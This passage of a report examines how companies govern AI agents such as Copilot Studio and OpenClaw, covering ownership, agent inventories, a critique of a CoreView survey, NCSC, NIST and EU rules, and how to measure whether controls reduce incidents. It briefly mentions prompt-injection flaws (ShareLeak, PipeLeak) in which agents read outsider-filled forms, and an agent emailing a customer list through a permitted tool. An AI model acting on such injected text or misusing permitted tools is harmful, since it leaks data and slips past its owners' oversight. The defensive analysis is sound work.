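Responsibility can be just as unclear inside the company. Iyer notes that when an agent does damage, the cause may lie with the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool or the manager who approved it. Iyer recommends naming someone in advance to answer for the agent's tools, its chains of actions and the points where its output passes to another team. Alerts also need to cover an agent's actions, not just its errors, because an agent that emails a customer list with a permitted tool produces no error message.

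The advice is sensible, but Iyer's evidence for it is thin. The study uses a model to score how well three kinds of engineering team would detect, contain and escalate a set of imagined failures, and teams built around AI do worst. Iyer acknowledges that the study didn't observe real teams, and that the main finding disappears without the assumption that teams built around AI have no named owners for these areas. The study therefore can't show that naming owners reduces incidents in practice.

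A company can assign an owner only to an agent it knows about. Microsoft's list of common Copilot Studio mistakes includes agents whose owners have left, and an administrator may not know about OpenClaw on an employee's laptop. A useful inventory would record who is responsible for each agent, which account it runs under, what tools it has and whose text it reads. The last item is easy to forget, but it would have drawn attention to the agents at risk from ShareLeak and PipeLeak, which read forms that outsiders could fill in.

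Defaults matter most for agents that nobody reviews. Some companies will reasonably let Copilot Studio agents that run overnight use their makers' credentials, but they should at least know which agents do.

### Companies that held back

Some companies have avoided these problems by waiting. In a survey published on 21 July 2026 by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, two-thirds of organisations said they had delayed or cancelled Copilot over security concerns. Palmer describes the respondents as security leaders but does not say how many there were. Three-quarters of top executives said they had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers.

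Of those whose organisations had delayed or cancelled, 73% gave as the reason that Copilot might bring confidential information to the surface. That is

0.73 × 0.67 ≈ 0.49,

or about half of all respondents, so the headline figure overstates how many held back for this particular reason. The survey also counts a short delay together with a cancellation. CoreView benefits if companies think their permissions need work, and its chief executive blamed "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up." He is probably right about the permissions, since Microsoft's own warnings about oversharing agree with him. But without the sample size or the method of recruitment, the two-thirds figure is better evidence that the worry is common than of how many companies share it.

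Waiting reduces the risk only if employees wait too. Some may turn to a personal Copilot or OpenClaw instead, which their employer can't supervise.

### Official guidance and legal duties

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to assume that prompt injection may never go away completely. It recommended limiting the damage with ordinary software controls outside the model and keeping logs that would reveal an attack, for example through failed tool calls. It also suggested that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk. This is more useful to a buyer than a general warning because it includes the option of not letting an agent both read outside email and send messages. However, vendors don't have to follow the advice.

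The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Iyer observes that the framework is deliberately general and does not explain how a team should assign ownership or decide when to undo a change. NIST's more recent work is closer to these products. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing agents. Neither step created a duty for vendors or their customers.

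European law does impose duties, but most apply only after a loss of data or to a particular use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, and a vendor that processes data for the company must inform the company without undue delay. A flaw that a researcher demonstrated on test accounts is generally not a breach, so the vendor can fix it and say little, as Microsoft did with the audit log.

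The EU's AI Act sets obligations according to what a system is for. An assistant used to rank job applicants falls under stricter rules, including on cybersecurity, than the same assistant used to summarise meetings. The stricter rules are still being phased in. The distinction is awkward for a general office assistant, because one employee may use it for both tasks.

### Whether governance reduces incidents

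Very little evidence shows that any of these measures leads to fewer or smaller incidents. CoreView's survey comes closest to testing whether they do. Palmer reports a link between security incidents in Microsoft 365 and the absence of at least one basic control, such as a second login factor for administrators, restrictions on powerful accounts or detection of tampering with settings.

The link may mean little. Suppose each of those three controls is in place at 70% of companies, independently of the others. The share of companies that lack at least one is

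1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66,

so two-thirds of all companies would fit the description, including many that never had an incident. A useful comparison would show how often incidents occurred with and without each control. The incidents also concerned Microsoft 365 in general, and Copilot may not have been involved in any of them.

Several companies changed their rules after a failure. Amazon required peer review after the Kiro outage, and Salesforce changed its default after PipeLeak. Both changes are plausible improvements, but the public accounts include no before-and-after figures to measure their effect.

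A single customer could not produce convincing figures on whether a new default reduces incidents. Suppose that one company in 1,000 has a serious incident with its assistant each year and that the default halves the rate. With 1,000 companies in each group, we would expect one incident without the default and perhaps none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 40,000 in each group, we would expect 40 and 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

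Only a vendor has enough customers to test a new default by giving it to half of them a few months before the rest and comparing the number of incidents in each group. This would take little extra work because vendors often release changes in stages anyway. The count would still miss incidents that nobody notices, so the vendor should also measure what it can observe directly, such as how many agents run without a sign-in or how many outgoing emails people refuse to approve.
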